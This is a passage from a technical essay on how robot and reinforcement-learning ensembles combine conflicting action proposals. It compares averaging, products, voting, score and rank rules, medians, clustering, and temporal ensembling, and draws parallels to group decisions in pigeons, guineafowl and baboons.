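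Suppose three policies choose between equally wide peaks at −0.6 and +0.6 with these probabilities:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy 3 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Sum | 1.801 | 1.199 |
| Product | 0.00081 | 0.00999 |

Adding favours left, while multiplying favours right by about twelve to one. Multiplying gives the correct result if the third policy has detected a cyclist on the left, but if that policy is just overconfident, it outweighs two sound ones. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto recommend keeping overconfident models out of a product for this reason, since any one of them can rule out an option by giving it zero probability.

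In *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, Urain, Li and colleagues (2021) control robot arms by multiplying action distributions, one for each objective, such as reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle. The usual fast method computes one action for each objective and adds the actions together, which can leave the arm stuck or oscillating. Urain and colleagues instead give every possible action a score, called an energy, for each objective. Each objective's distribution is proportional to the exponential of its energy, so multiplying the distributions adds the energies. Near an obstacle, accelerations that would bring the arm too close get an energy of minus infinity, which no other objective can outweigh.

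Their program draws candidate accelerations from a Gaussian, scores them, moves the Gaussian towards the better ones and repeats. It returns the best candidate it has scored rather than the Gaussian's centre, which matters if good candidates lie on both sides of an obstacle.

A product helps only if the policies share some acceptable action, and two confident, opposed Gaussians share none. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) starts from a product of robot policies but implements it as a weighted average of their scores, where a score is the direction in which to change an action to make it more probable. The paper argues that this keeps the combined score within the range that the individual policies span and so prevents extreme behaviour. That range includes the middle, so the method can still produce a compromise when the policies share no acceptable action.

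### Plurality and approval voting

In plurality voting, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. Binning is plurality voting with bins as the options. Duell and Udluft call it majority voting, although the fullest bin may not hold a majority of the proposals.

The density rule is closer to approval voting, in which voters approve any number of options and the option with the most approvals wins. The match is exact with a box-shaped kernel, which is 1 up to a distance h and 0 beyond it. Each member then approves every proposal within h of its own. In the larger steering group, with h = 0.06, the proposal at −0.60 gets three approvals and every other proposal gets two. With h = 0.03, each left proposal gets only its own member's approval, and the two right proposals win with two each. A Gaussian kernel replaces yes-or-no approvals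 with graded scores, making the rule a form of score voting.

When a group has only two members, their proposals always tie, because each scores 1 + exp(−d²/r²) whatever the kernel width. A program that breaks ties by list order will therefore always choose the first member's proposal.

Similar options split the vote in plurality elections, just as the nine bins split the left proposals. Approval voting and the density rule avoid this by letting neighbouring proposals support one another, but neither protects against near-duplicate voters. Suppose three independently trained policies steer left, and four policies saved a few steps apart in one training run steer right. Right wins four to three, although the four may share a single mistake. We can't tell from the proposals alone whether policies agree because they have independent evidence or because they have a common origin.

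The mode with the most proposals may also be worse than another. The hedging system that Maggiolo and colleagues trained found the better peak in only about 26% of runs, so a mixture of such policies would choose that peak about as often. A majority vote among 25 of them would choose it only about 0.5% of the time, and adding members would lower that rate further. Majority voting helps only when each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

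One response is to weigh an action's popularity against its value. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse training that maximises reward R minus β times the reverse KL divergence from a reference policy. At the optimum, the log of the probability ratio between two actions equals the same log ratio under the reference policy plus (R₁ − R₂)/β. If the reference policy goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and going right earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy goes right more often than left when β is below about 0.25.

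When both sides have equal reward, the ratio stays at 60 to 40 for every β. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. Popularity then hardly matters, and even a small error in the estimated reward can decide which way the car goes.

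## Voting with scores and medians

A proposal gives one action but not how the policy rates the alternatives. A policy that proposes −0.60 may rate +0.60 almost as highly and 0 as disastrous, but a rule that receives only −0.60 can't take this into account. If each policy scores every option instead, the group can reject a low-scoring action that lies between two proposals.

### A robot that scores every steering option

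Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes a control architecture for mobile robots that chooses a steering command by voting, "without the need to average commands". The name stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation. Its voters are separate programs called behaviours, which handle jobs such as avoiding obstacles, following a road or heading for a goal. Each behaviour gives every available steering curvature a vote from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). A central program, the arbiter, then combines the votes:

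1. It multiplies each behaviour's votes by a weight that reflects its priority, and adds up the results for each option.
2. It smooths the totals by blending each one with its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights.
3. It finds the highest smoothed total, fits a parabola through it and the totals on either side, and steers to the parabola's peak.

Suppose both members of the small steering group can evaluate every angle, and each slightly prefers its own side. Their votes might look like this:

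| Steering value | Left member | Right member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 | 1.8 |

Straight ahead comes last by a wide margin. The two swerves tie because the votes are mirror images, so the arbiter still needs a tie-break, but either choice is safe. DAMN can also run a behaviour that votes against reversing the current turn, which acts as a memory and reduces oscillation.

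Score voting can still choose a compromise, and sometimes the compromise is the right action. If the obstacle disappears and both members give straight ahead +0.95, straight ahead totals 1.9 and beats both swerves. In an illustration of DAMN, one behaviour favours a curvature of 0.040 and another favours 0.000. Both also give fairly high votes to nearby curvatures, so the total peaks at 0.035. Smoothing and interpolation then produce a command of 0.033.

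Whether such a compromise is safe depends on how the behaviours produce their votes. DAMN's goal-seeking behaviour computes one desired turn and gives other turns votes that taper off with distance from it. A human operator's command enters the vote in the same way. A neighbouring turn can therefore get a high vote just for being close to the desired one, without any program having checked it. Adding the votes of two such behaviours, centred on −0.6 and +0.6, and choosing the highest total is equivalent to searching the whole range for the highest density of proposals. If each bell curve has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the total is 1.39 at 0, 1.35 at ±0.3, and lower still further out, so the car steers at 0 and hits the obstacle.

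A third behaviour that votes −1 on all blocked angles would lower the total at 0 to 0.39. Before smoothing, the best remaining option is the edge of the blocked range, at −0.3 or +0.3. DAMN's obstacle avoidance also votes against near misses, which moves the choice further from the obstacle.

Smoothing the totals can hide a narrow obstacle. Suppose a post stands between two narrow gaps, and the totals for five neighbouring options are −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, with −1 everywhere beyond them. Replacing each total with the mean of itself and its two neighbours gives the post 1/3 and each gap −1/3, so the robot drives into the post. The smoothing has to be narrow compared with the gaps.

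Other behaviours can outvote a −1. If three behaviours each give straight ahead +0.9 and a left turn +0.1, while obstacle avoidance gives them −1 and +1, straight ahead wins by 1.7 to 1.3 under equal weights. DAMN deals with this by giving obstacle avoidance a high weight. In tests that combined obstacle avoidance with goal seeking, the robot reached its goals without collisions whether that weight was 0.75 or 0.9. For speed, DAMN uses a stricter rule in which each behaviour outputs the highest speed that meets its own constraint and the arbiter takes the lowest of these.

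Converting scores into a single command, the last step, can also reintroduce averaging. Pfluger (1993), in *A fuzzy logic approach to command arbitration*, extended an earlier version of this voting scheme with fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of preference. A fuzzy controller must turn a curve of preferences into one number, often by taking the curve's centre of gravity. If the curve has equal humps at −0.6 and +0.6 and is zero in between, that centre is 0. Pfluger found that existing methods handled prohibitions badly and developed a new one to correct this.

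The *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* page from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute describes a second scheme, in which behaviours score possible states of the world instead of commands. The arbiter keeps a local map of these scores and uses it to evaluate the available actions. A behaviour can then mark a place as bad without working out which steering commands lead there.

### Letting every critic score every proposal

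Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function, or critic, alongside each actor. An ensemble of these pairs can vote by score without listing every possible action. Each actor proposes an action, every critic scores every proposal, and the program executes the proposal aᵢ with the highest total Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, aᵢ). The midpoint between two modes can win only if some actor proposes it, and accurate critics would score it too low to win.

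*SUNRISE* (2020) uses a version of this rule to explore during training. It executes the proposal that maximises

Q_mean(s, a) + λQ_std(s, a),

where Q_mean is the average of the critics' scores, Q_std is their standard deviation, and λ sets how much the method favours uncertain actions. Suppose two critics score a left swerve at 0.9 and 1.1, and a right swerve at 0.5 and 1.3. The means are 1.0 and 0.9, and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4. With λ = 0, left wins. With λ = 1, right wins by 1.3 to 1.1, because the critics disagree about it and trying it would teach them more.

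*HypEMBER* (2026) reports that SUNRISE executes the mean of its actors' actions after training. The controller can therefore execute a compromise action that the critics never scored. The critics could score the mean as one more candidate with little extra computation.

*Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) selects one actor to use at run time instead of combining actions. For each state in a batch, every critic scores every actor's action, and the method takes a chosen quantile of each actor's scores, such as the median. It then averages each actor's quantiles over the batch and keeps the actor with the highest average. Because only that actor runs, the method can't average actions from two modes, but it also gives up any benefit from combining actors after training.

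Adding critics' scores makes sense only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. Saphal and colleagues argue that independently trained value functions settle at different fixed points, so their values can't be used to compare actions from different policies. One reason is that each critic usually estimates the reward for taking an action and then following its own actor. The critic of a policy that passes an obstacle on the left may give a right swerve a low score because its actor would then steer back towards the obstacle. Each critic may therefore score its own actor's proposal higher, even though both plans are good.

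Differences in scale also distort the total. Suppose two critics score left at 1.0 and right at 0.8, while a third, trained with rewards ten times as large, scores left at 8 and right at 10. Right wins by 11.6 to 10, although two of the three critics score left higher. Adding a constant to all of one critic's scores doesn't change which option wins, since it raises every total equally. Using each option's median score instead of the sum gives left 1.0 and right 0.8, so the third critic's larger scale no longer decides the result.

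Saphal and colleagues combine discrete actions by majority vote, without comparing values. For continuous actions, they list averaging and the rules that Duell and Udluft proposed. Their ensembles scored highest on five of six simulated movement tasks. On Half Cheetah, a running task, the ensemble scored 11,658, while the algorithm that trained its members scored 7,269 on its own. The paper gives one score per task, without separate scores for each rule for combining continuous actions.

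The method for selecting members can fail to record an error against any policy when an averaging ensemble splits between modes. It records one only if the policy's estimated error is large and its action lies within 0.005 to 0.01 of the ensemble's action. When the larger steering group averages its proposals to −0.116, no member is that close, so the method records no error for the collision.

### Ranks instead of values

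Another way to avoid mismatched scales is to use only the order in which each member ranks the options, so that multiplying one member's rewards by ten doesn't change the result. In the Borda count, which ensemble researchers call rank voting, each member gives n − 1 points to the best of n options, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. When the small steering group ranks left, straight ahead and right this way, left and right get three points each and straight ahead gets none.

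Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, tested rank voting on a standard problem in which a weak car must back away from a hill to gain enough speed to climb it. The ensemble members learned from the same experience, but each received a different extra reward as a hint. One rewarded moving right, towards the goal, and another rewarded height. The extra rewards left the best policy unchanged but altered the values, so adding the values could let one member dominate.

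Over 1,000 runs, the ensemble with these two hints averaged about 211 steps per attempt, compared with 283 for the height hint alone, 310 for the rightward hint alone, and 336 without a hint. Harutyunyan and colleagues also report that rank voting beat majority voting and a method based on Q-values, but give no figures for that comparison. In a follow-up, *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015), rank voting was slightly better than the other voting scheme, but the difference was not statistically significant.

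Chourasia and Singla obtained a different ordering on four grid puzzles with seven discrete actions. Rank voting earned average rewards of 0.01 to 0.09, about the same as averaging the Q-values. Majority voting earned 0.13 to 0.53, and following one randomly chosen member for a whole episode earned 0.38 to 0.90. These scores come from training on puzzles that rarely give a reward, so they mostly reflect how well each rule explores. They don't show which rule would choose best among fully trained policies.

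Ranks discard the size of a difference, which can be dangerous. Suppose four members fail to detect an obstacle and score straight ahead at 1.00, left at 0.99 and right at 0.98. A fifth detects it and scores left at 1.00, right at 0.99 and straight ahead at −10. Straight ahead wins the Borda count with eight points to left's six. If the scores were added instead, left would win with 4.96 to straight ahead's −6, because the fifth member's −10 outweighs the other four's slight preference for straight ahead.

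A Borda count can also choose differently when the list of options gains a near-duplicate. Suppose three members prefer left to right and two prefer right to left, so left wins by three points to two. Now add a second right swerve that every member rates just below the first:

| Option | Points from three members | Points from two members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 each | 0 each | 6 |
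| First right swerve | 1 each | 2 each | 7 |
| Second right swerve | 0 each | 1 each | 2 |

The winner changes to right, although no member has changed its preference between left and right. Near-duplicates are common when the options are the members' own proposals, so the number of proposals on each side can affect the result even if every member ranks them honestly.

### The median and the voter in the middle

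Finding the median requires only the order of the proposals along a line, not scores or ranks of other options. For the larger steering group, the median is −0.55. If the proposal at +0.62 moved to +1, the mean would shift right but the median would stay at −0.55.

*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) defines a median as any value with at least half of the sample at or below it and at least half at or above it. If two members propose −0.65 and −0.55 and the other two propose 0.55 and 0.65, every value from −0.55 to 0.55 is a median. The usual convention is to average the middle two proposals, which gives 0 and causes a crash. The paper instead uses the lower median by default. Here that is −0.55, which is also the result of adding an extra vote at −1.

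The median of an odd number of proposals is always one of them, but it can be a poor choice among the majority's proposals. When three of five members go left, the median is the left proposal closest to the obstacle. If the left proposals are −0.65, −0.60 and −0.31, the car steers to −0.31 and only just gets past. A single faulty member can also decide the result. With proposals of −0.70, −0.60, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.80, the median is 0.05, the only one of the five that causes a collision.

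The best-known argument for the median is Duncan Black's median voter theorem, from 1948, which concerns options along a line, such as possible tax rates. It assumes that voters have single-peaked preferences: each has one favourite, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite m then beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. More than half of the voters have a favourite at or to the left of m. Any option x to the right of m is further to the right of their favourites than m is, so they all vote for m over x. The same argument applies to options to the left.

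Hervé Moulin later showed that medians also resist exaggeration under such preferences. A voter whose favourite lies to the right of the median can't pull the result further right by naming a more extreme value. The same holds for his more general rules, which add fixed extra votes.

Black's assumption fails when there is an obstacle. A member that proposes −0.6 ranks a right swerve above driving straight ahead, even if it slightly prefers its own side and even though 0 is closer to its proposal. In the group with the faulty proposal of 0.05, the other four members would all vote for any of the swerves over the median. Q has a single peak within each side of the obstacle, so the theorem applies to members that have agreed on a side.

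### Medians of actions with several components

Many actions consist of several numbers, and such actions have no single order from which to take a median. The simplest extension takes the median of each component separately, but this can fail even when the number of policies is odd and every proposal is safe. Suppose three policies propose the positions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.9, −0.9), and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at the origin. The median of each component is 0, so the robot goes to (0, 0), the centre of the obstacle, although every proposed position was at least 1 away from it.

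Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, because for odd-sized groups the rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous, and no such rule can always stay out of a free-standing obstacle. The proposals that cause the failure depend on the choice of axes, and nothing in the task makes one choice correct. If the designer rotates the axes by 45° before taking the medians, the same three proposals give (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates, which is 0.71 from the centre and safe.

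With three components, the component-wise median can lie outside the region that the proposals span. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose component-wise median is (0, 0, 0). If the components were the power of three motors, each policy would run one motor at full power. The median would turn all three off, while the mean would still run each at a third of full power.

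The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the proposals, always lies within the region they span. For the three positions around the obstacle, however, it is about (0.21, 0.21), which is still inside the obstacle. It also protects less against exaggeration. The same paper cites a 1984 result by Kim and Roush that in two dimensions the only strategy-proof, anonymous and continuous rules are generalised component-wise medians.

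Voters face the same problem when they decide several questions separately. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that the winning combination of answers can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In the smallest example, three people vote for a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes for a Republican for a different office and for Democrats for the other two. Democrats win all three offices by two votes to one, but nobody voted for three Democrats. If 1 stands for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat, the ballots are the same as the three motor proposals, and the majority choice for each office is the median of the votes.

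Brams and colleagues note that the paradox can't happen with two offices and two parties. If more than half of the voters choose a Democrat for each office, the two majorities must overlap, so at least one person voted for both winners. The paradox becomes possible with two offices once voters have a third option, such as abstaining. Each component of a continuous action can take far more than two values, so two components were enough to put the robot inside the obstacle. One policy proposed 0 for the first component, another proposed 0 for the second, and none proposed both.

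Brams and colleagues found this paradox in a real election, in the votes that 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 ballot propositions in 1990. The example is less striking than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers, most of which must receive no votes. The discrepancy is harder to dismiss when there are only two questions. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both a budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, but only 18% of members voted for both.

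Brams and colleagues also explain the assumption behind voting office by office. The winner is the same as if each ballot gave every combination one point for each office where the two agree and subtracted one point for each office where they differ. The component-wise median rests on a similar assumption, because it minimises the total distance to the proposals, measured by adding up the differences in each component. The assumption is that an action close to a proposal in every component is nearly as good as the proposal, which is false when an obstacle lies between them.

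### Medians of overlapping predictions

Temporal ensembling normally takes a weighted mean of the overlapping predictions for each moment. *Median Temporal Ensembling* replaces the mean with the component-wise median, which takes one line of code and no retraining. If six predictions are 0.60 and a faulty seventh is −1, their mean is 0.37 but their median is 0.60. As long as fewer than half of the predictions are faulty, each component of the median stays within the range of the non-faulty ones, however extreme the faulty values are.

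The clearest practical test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a can into a bin. With working cameras, it always succeeded. When two of every seven queries to the policy received blank camera images, the success rate fell to 51.0% using the mean of the predicted actions and 69.0% using the median. With three blank queries in seven, the rates were 12.0% and 18.5%, and with four, both methods failed every time. The median recovered only part of the loss because a policy without camera images often predicted a wrong action within the range of the sound predictions.

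The paper also reports tests in which some observations were deliberately corrupted. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and amount of corruption, the median was never worse than the mean, and it was significantly better in 15. Neither method helps if the corruption shifts all the predictions by the same amount, because the mean and the median then shift with them.

On clean data, the median made no difference in five of eight configurations. In the other three, it lowered the can task's success rate by 0.04 and raised scores on the T-shaped block task by about 0.07 and 0.02 in two configurations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

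The median almost never matched an actual prediction. In one setting with corrupted observations, it matched one in only 0.03% of the affected time steps, because its components usually came from different predictions. Executing the medoid, which is the prediction closest to the others, avoids this. In a 50-episode test with deliberate corruption, the mean succeeded in 60% of episodes, the median in 88%, and two kinds of medoid in 94% and 96%. In larger comparisons with 200 episodes, the medoids' success rates were 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher than the median's, but these differences were not statistically significant. Mixing components did little visible harm here. The median was typically close to an actual prediction, with a gap equal to 13% of the average distance between predictions.

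These experiments test whether a rule can ignore corrupted predictions, but not whether it can choose between competing good actions. The task with the T-shaped block comes closest to testing this, but Diffusion Policy tends to keep to one side of the block within a run, so its overlapping predictions may rarely differ on which side to use.

If a policy did switch sides, the median would shorten the dangerous period but not remove it. Suppose every chunk generated before some moment predicts −0.6 and every later chunk predicts +0.6. With seven or eight predictions for each step, an equally weighted mean moves gradually from −0.6 to +0.6 and spends seven consecutive steps in the blocked range. The median stays at −0.6 until the predictions split four to four, outputs 0 for one step, and then jumps to +0.6.

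## Averaging close proposals and choosing between distant ones

A two-stage rule can avoid passing through 0 by choosing a side before averaging. It sorts the proposals into groups of similar actions, chooses one group, usually the largest, and executes that group's mean. In the steering example with five proposals, three are left and two are right, so the car steers to −0.60, the mean of the left proposals. The small errors in −0.65 and −0.55 cancel, and the right proposals don't affect the angle.

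The rule keeps most of the benefit of averaging because it leaves out only the proposals that approximate a different action. If the three left members make independent errors of equal variance, their mean has a third of the expected squared error of a single left proposal.

This is a plurality vote between clusters of similar proposals, followed by averaging within the winning cluster. Two clusters of equal size still tie, so the small steering group needs a tie-break, and the action jumps whenever a different cluster wins.

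### Where one group ends and the next begins

A simple way to form groups is to link any two proposals less than a distance h apart and treat each connected set as a group. In the larger set of steering proposals, any h between 0.05 and 1.15 gives one left group and one right group. As with the kernel width in the density rule, a smaller value such as 0.04 splits the left proposals, so the right pair wins.

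Links can also chain distant proposals into one group. Suppose twelve policies propose positions evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around a round pillar. Neighbouring positions are 0.52 apart, so with h = 0.6 all twelve form one group, whose mean is the centre of the pillar. Limiting the total width of a group prevents this. In the steering example, the blocked range is 0.6 wide, so a group narrower than that can't contain safe proposals from both sides. In two dimensions, the mean of a narrow group can still fall inside an obstacle. Two positions 0.3 apart on the edge of a pillar of radius 0.5 have a midpoint 0.02 inside it. A good limit depends on the size and shape of the obstacle, which can't be determined from the proposals alone.

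### Weighting predictions by similarity

A gentler approach keeps every prediction but gives less weight to those that differ from the newest one. *CogACT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each chunk contains the current action and 15 future ones, and Li and colleagues warn that overlapping predictions can belong to different modes.

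Their remedy compares each older prediction aₖ with the newest one, a₀, using cosine similarity:

cos(a₀, aₖ) = a₀ · aₖ / (|a₀||aₖ|).

This is 1 if the two actions point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The weight of each prediction is then

wₖ = exp(0.1 × cos(a₀, aₖ)).

The printed formula doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. It would give 1.33 for two identical predictions of 0.6, so the program presumably rescales the weights to add up to one.

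The factor of 0.1 makes the weights nearly equal, since no prediction can have more than 1.22 times the weight of another. Suppose the newest prediction is +0.6 and the only older one is −0.6. Their weights are e^0.1 = 1.105 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905, or 55% and 45% after rescaling. The weighted average is 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.06, and the car hits the obstacle. The average of these two predictions would clear the obstacle only if the factor were at least 0.55.

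The weighting also doesn't help when a policy changes sides. Suppose the robot combines eight predictions at each step, and from some point on, every new prediction is +0.6 instead of −0.6. As the new predictions replace the old ones, these weights produce four consecutive commands inside the blocked range. A plain mean produces three, plus one command exactly on each edge.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found an improvement on simulated tasks such as picking up a can or putting a carrot on a plate. Success averaged 62.5% with their weights and 58.9% with temporal ensembling's preset weights. Nearly all of the gain came from one robot, the WidowX, whose success rate rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. They attribute the gain to weighting by similarity. But their weights are also almost equal, unlike the preset ones, so the gain could come from plain averaging.

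### A vote between similar and dissimilar predictions

An experiment by Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, separates these explanations. They trained one model and compared five ways of using its overlapping predictions. The success rates, in per cent, cover two simulated settings for a Google robot, one closely matched to real scenes and one with altered lighting, backgrounds and textures, and one setting for the WidowX:

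| Rule | Google robot, matched | Google robot, altered | WidowX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No combining | 60.9 | 56.3 | 24.0 | 47.1 |
| Preset weights | 70.5 | 60.3 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| CogACT's similarity weights | 71.9 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 60.4 |
| Plain mean | 72.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| VOTE | 74.9 | 60.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |

The plain mean did slightly better than CogACT's weights, which suggests that similarity weighting does not explain why CogACT's weights did better than the preset ones.

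The last row is Lin and colleagues' own method, VOTE, which comes closer to a true two-stage rule. It splits eight predictions into two sets by their cosine similarity to the newest one. Those above 0.5, including the newest itself, form the similar set, and the rest form the dissimilar set. The robot executes the mean of the larger set, or of the dissimilar set if the two are the same size.

This works as intended with two opposed modes. In the larger steering group, the result is −0.60 whichever member's proposal counts as newest. When a policy switches from left to right, the command stays at −0.6 until five of the eight predictions are to steer right, then jumps directly to +0.6.

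VOTE can fail when there are more than two modes, because predictions that differ from the newest one may also differ from one another. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle. Four predictions, including the newest, are to reverse, two are to go forward and left at 45°, and two are to go forward and right at 45°. The similar and dissimilar sets have four predictions each, and VOTE breaks the tie in favor of the dissimilar set, whose mean points straight ahead into the obstacle. A rule that formed three groups would have chosen reversing, which had twice as many predictions as either of the other options.

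The similar set can also contain two modes. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so two predictions on opposite sides of the newest one can be almost 120° apart and still be in the same set. The measure also mixes different kinds of movement. Both papers define an action as three changes of position, three changes of rotation and a gripper setting of 0 or 1. If the formula compares all seven numbers, two actions that move sideways by +0.5 and −0.5, with the gripper at 1 and everything else at 0, have a similarity of (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6, so VOTE would average them and cancel the movement.

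The evidence that voting beats a plain mean is weak. On the WidowX, where the gap was largest, Lin and colleagues ran 24 trials on each of four tasks, so 58.3% and 53.2% differ by about five successes in 96 runs, which chance could easily produce. But they report that VOTE beat the other rules at every threshold they tried from 0 to 0.8, so its lead doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

The tasks also don't show whether VOTE avoids compromise actions. Its network is deterministic, so its predictions disagree only because the observations change. Voting may help by discarding outdated or mistaken predictions, much as a median does.

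### Comparing plans instead of single actions

Two chunks can propose the same action for the present moment and still belong to different plans, as happened in Peng and colleagues' navigation data. *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole chunks. Its model, MINT, describes a chunk at several levels of detail. The coarsest level is a single code, called an intent token, from a learned list. Training requires this code alone to reproduce as much of the movement as possible, so it has to capture the slow, overall shape. Finer codes add the details. Chunks with the same first code tended to be the same kind of movement, such as picking something up or rotating clockwise.

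MINT averages the overlapping predictions with weights proportional to exp(β × similarity), where similarity compares the newest chunk's intent code with an older chunk's. An older chunk that follows a different plan can therefore lose influence before its actions diverge. If two codes have a similarity of −1, the newer chunk gets 55% of the weight when β is 0.1 and 95% when β is about 1.5. Even at the higher β, the result is a weighted mean, so many old chunks can outweigh one new one.

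Huang and colleagues compared the weighting rules on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Long consists of long manipulation tasks, and CALVIN measures how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completes on average.

| Weights based on | LIBERO-Long success | CALVIN tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No combining | 85.8% | 4.09 |
| Preset values | 89.2% | 4.32 |
| Similarity of actions | 90.4% | 4.10 |
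| Similarity of intent codes | 93.2% | 4.57 |

On CALVIN, comparing actions was barely better than not combining predictions, while comparing plans gave a clear improvement. A robot in that benchmark must switch from one task to the next, and an older chunk may still be finishing the previous task. The result therefore supports separating old plans from new ones. This is related to choosing between two equally good routes, but it is easier because the newest chunk is usually the right one to follow.

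### Pigeons that share a route

Groups of animals face a similar problem when their members prefer different directions but want to stay together. Homing pigeons are convenient for studying this because each bird learns its own route home after repeated flights from the same place, and keeps to it. In *From compromise to leadership in pigeon homing*, Biro, Sumpter and colleagues (2006) released pairs of birds with different routes and tracked them by GPS. If the routes were close together, the pair flew between them. Beyond a critical distance, the birds either split up or one led the other along its own route. A later study, *Pairs of pigeons act as behavioural units*, gives this distance as about 575 metres.

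The threshold isn't fixed in pigeons. In the later study, 16 birds first learned routes in eight pairs, and the researchers then released every combination of two pairs together. In the 24 flights with a clear outcome, the four birds took a compromise route nine times and followed one pair's route 15 times. They sometimes compromised even when the pairs' routes were 1,500 metres apart on average.

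The birds also don't need separate rules for compromise and leadership, since Biro and colleagues' model produced both from the same simple behaviour. Pettit, Perna and colleagues measured such behaviour in 80 pairs in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* (2013). A bird turned towards a partner more than 3 metres away, matched its partner's direction, and was also drawn to its own learned route. In solo flights, the pull towards that route was strongest about 212 metres away from it and weaker further out. When two routes are 575 metres apart, a bird midway between them is 288 metres from its own, beyond the point of strongest pull. This may help explain why birds stop compromising when their routes are about that far apart.

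Pettit and colleagues found that the bird that flew faster when alone tended to get in front, and that the bird in front had more influence on the route, though its own route wasn't necessarily better. In the terms of the symmetry proof, the difference in speed breaks the tie by giving one bird a special role.

When pigeons do average their routes, they can improve them. In a 2017 experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route over 12 flights from a site 8.4 kilometres from home, then made 12 more with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five generations. By the end, the birds in these chains flew more direct routes than birds that had made 60 flights alone or with a fixed partner. The original explanation was that the birds recognised better routes and passed them on.

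*Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* tests that explanation against simpler ones. It built artificial chains from the routes of solo birds, combining the routes under seven strategies, such as always following the bird with the shorter route or giving the experienced bird more weight. Only equal averaging matched both the directness of the real routes and the experienced birds' influence on them, which was almost exactly half. Always following the better bird gave routes no more direct than averaging did. Choosing the best weights for each pair gave the most direct routes, but these were more direct than the ones real birds flew.

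Equal influence on average doesn't prove that each pair averaged, because it would also occur if one bird led each pair and the experienced bird was the leader in half of them. But following a random leader wouldn't make routes more direct over the generations, so the improvement is better evidence for averaging. The analysis also left out pairs that split, since it excluded flights in which the birds were ever 250 metres or more apart. The task suited averaging too, because the birds had a single destination and their detours were largely errors around one good route.

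Even so, the chains used their members' knowledge inefficiently. Each new bird contributed half of the next route, so earlier birds' contributions shrank with every replacement. After five generations, a chain performed about as well as an equal average of 2.1 birds' routes.

### When guineafowl and baboons follow a majority

In larger groups, animals also choose between clusters of different sizes. For *Compromise or choose*, Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine (2024) fitted almost all the adults in two groups of vulturine guineafowl, large ground-dwelling birds, in Kenya with GPS trackers that recorded their positions once a second. The researchers counted an initiation as successful if one bird moved away from another and the second then followed, and as failed if the first bird came back instead.

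To find the critical angle, they took cases in which two birds had set off in different directions and a third had followed. They sorted these cases by the angle between the two directions, in steps of 12°, and looked at where the followers went. One peak midway between the directions meant that followers compromised, and two peaks meant that they chose one of them. The change from compromising to choosing came between 78° and 130° in the first group and at about 117° in the second, which provided less data.

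The guineafowl study repeated the methods of earlier work on a troop of wild olive baboons, which switched from averaging to choosing when the directions differed by between 72° and 96°. *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons* (2015) reports that followers chose by majority when the directions differed widely. Baboons picked the larger cluster about 80% of the time once it had at least three more members than the other. For guineafowl to reach the same rate, the larger cluster needed a lead of eight or nine members in one group and four or five in the other.

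Together, these habits amount to a two-stage rule, although no animal has to sort proposals or count votes for the whole group. In the simulations in *Decision versus compromise for animal groups in motion*, individuals only adjust their steering to their neighbours' movements, and the group can still settle on one direction. Animals can also stay where they are, an option that most aggregation rules lack. Guineafowl and baboons were less likely to follow when many initiators disagreed.

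### Why an animal can postpone the choice

A single animal faces the same decision when it approaches two equally attractive targets. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, modelled this with groups of neurons that each represent the direction to one target. Neurons with similar directions excite each other, and neurons with very different directions inhibit each other. The strength of the interaction between two directions at an angle θ is

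J = cos(π(|θ|/π)^ν),

where ν is a tuning parameter. When ν = 1, J is just cos θ, so excitation turns into inhibition at 90°. When ν = 0.5, this happens at 45°. The animal moves in the average direction of the neurons that are active.

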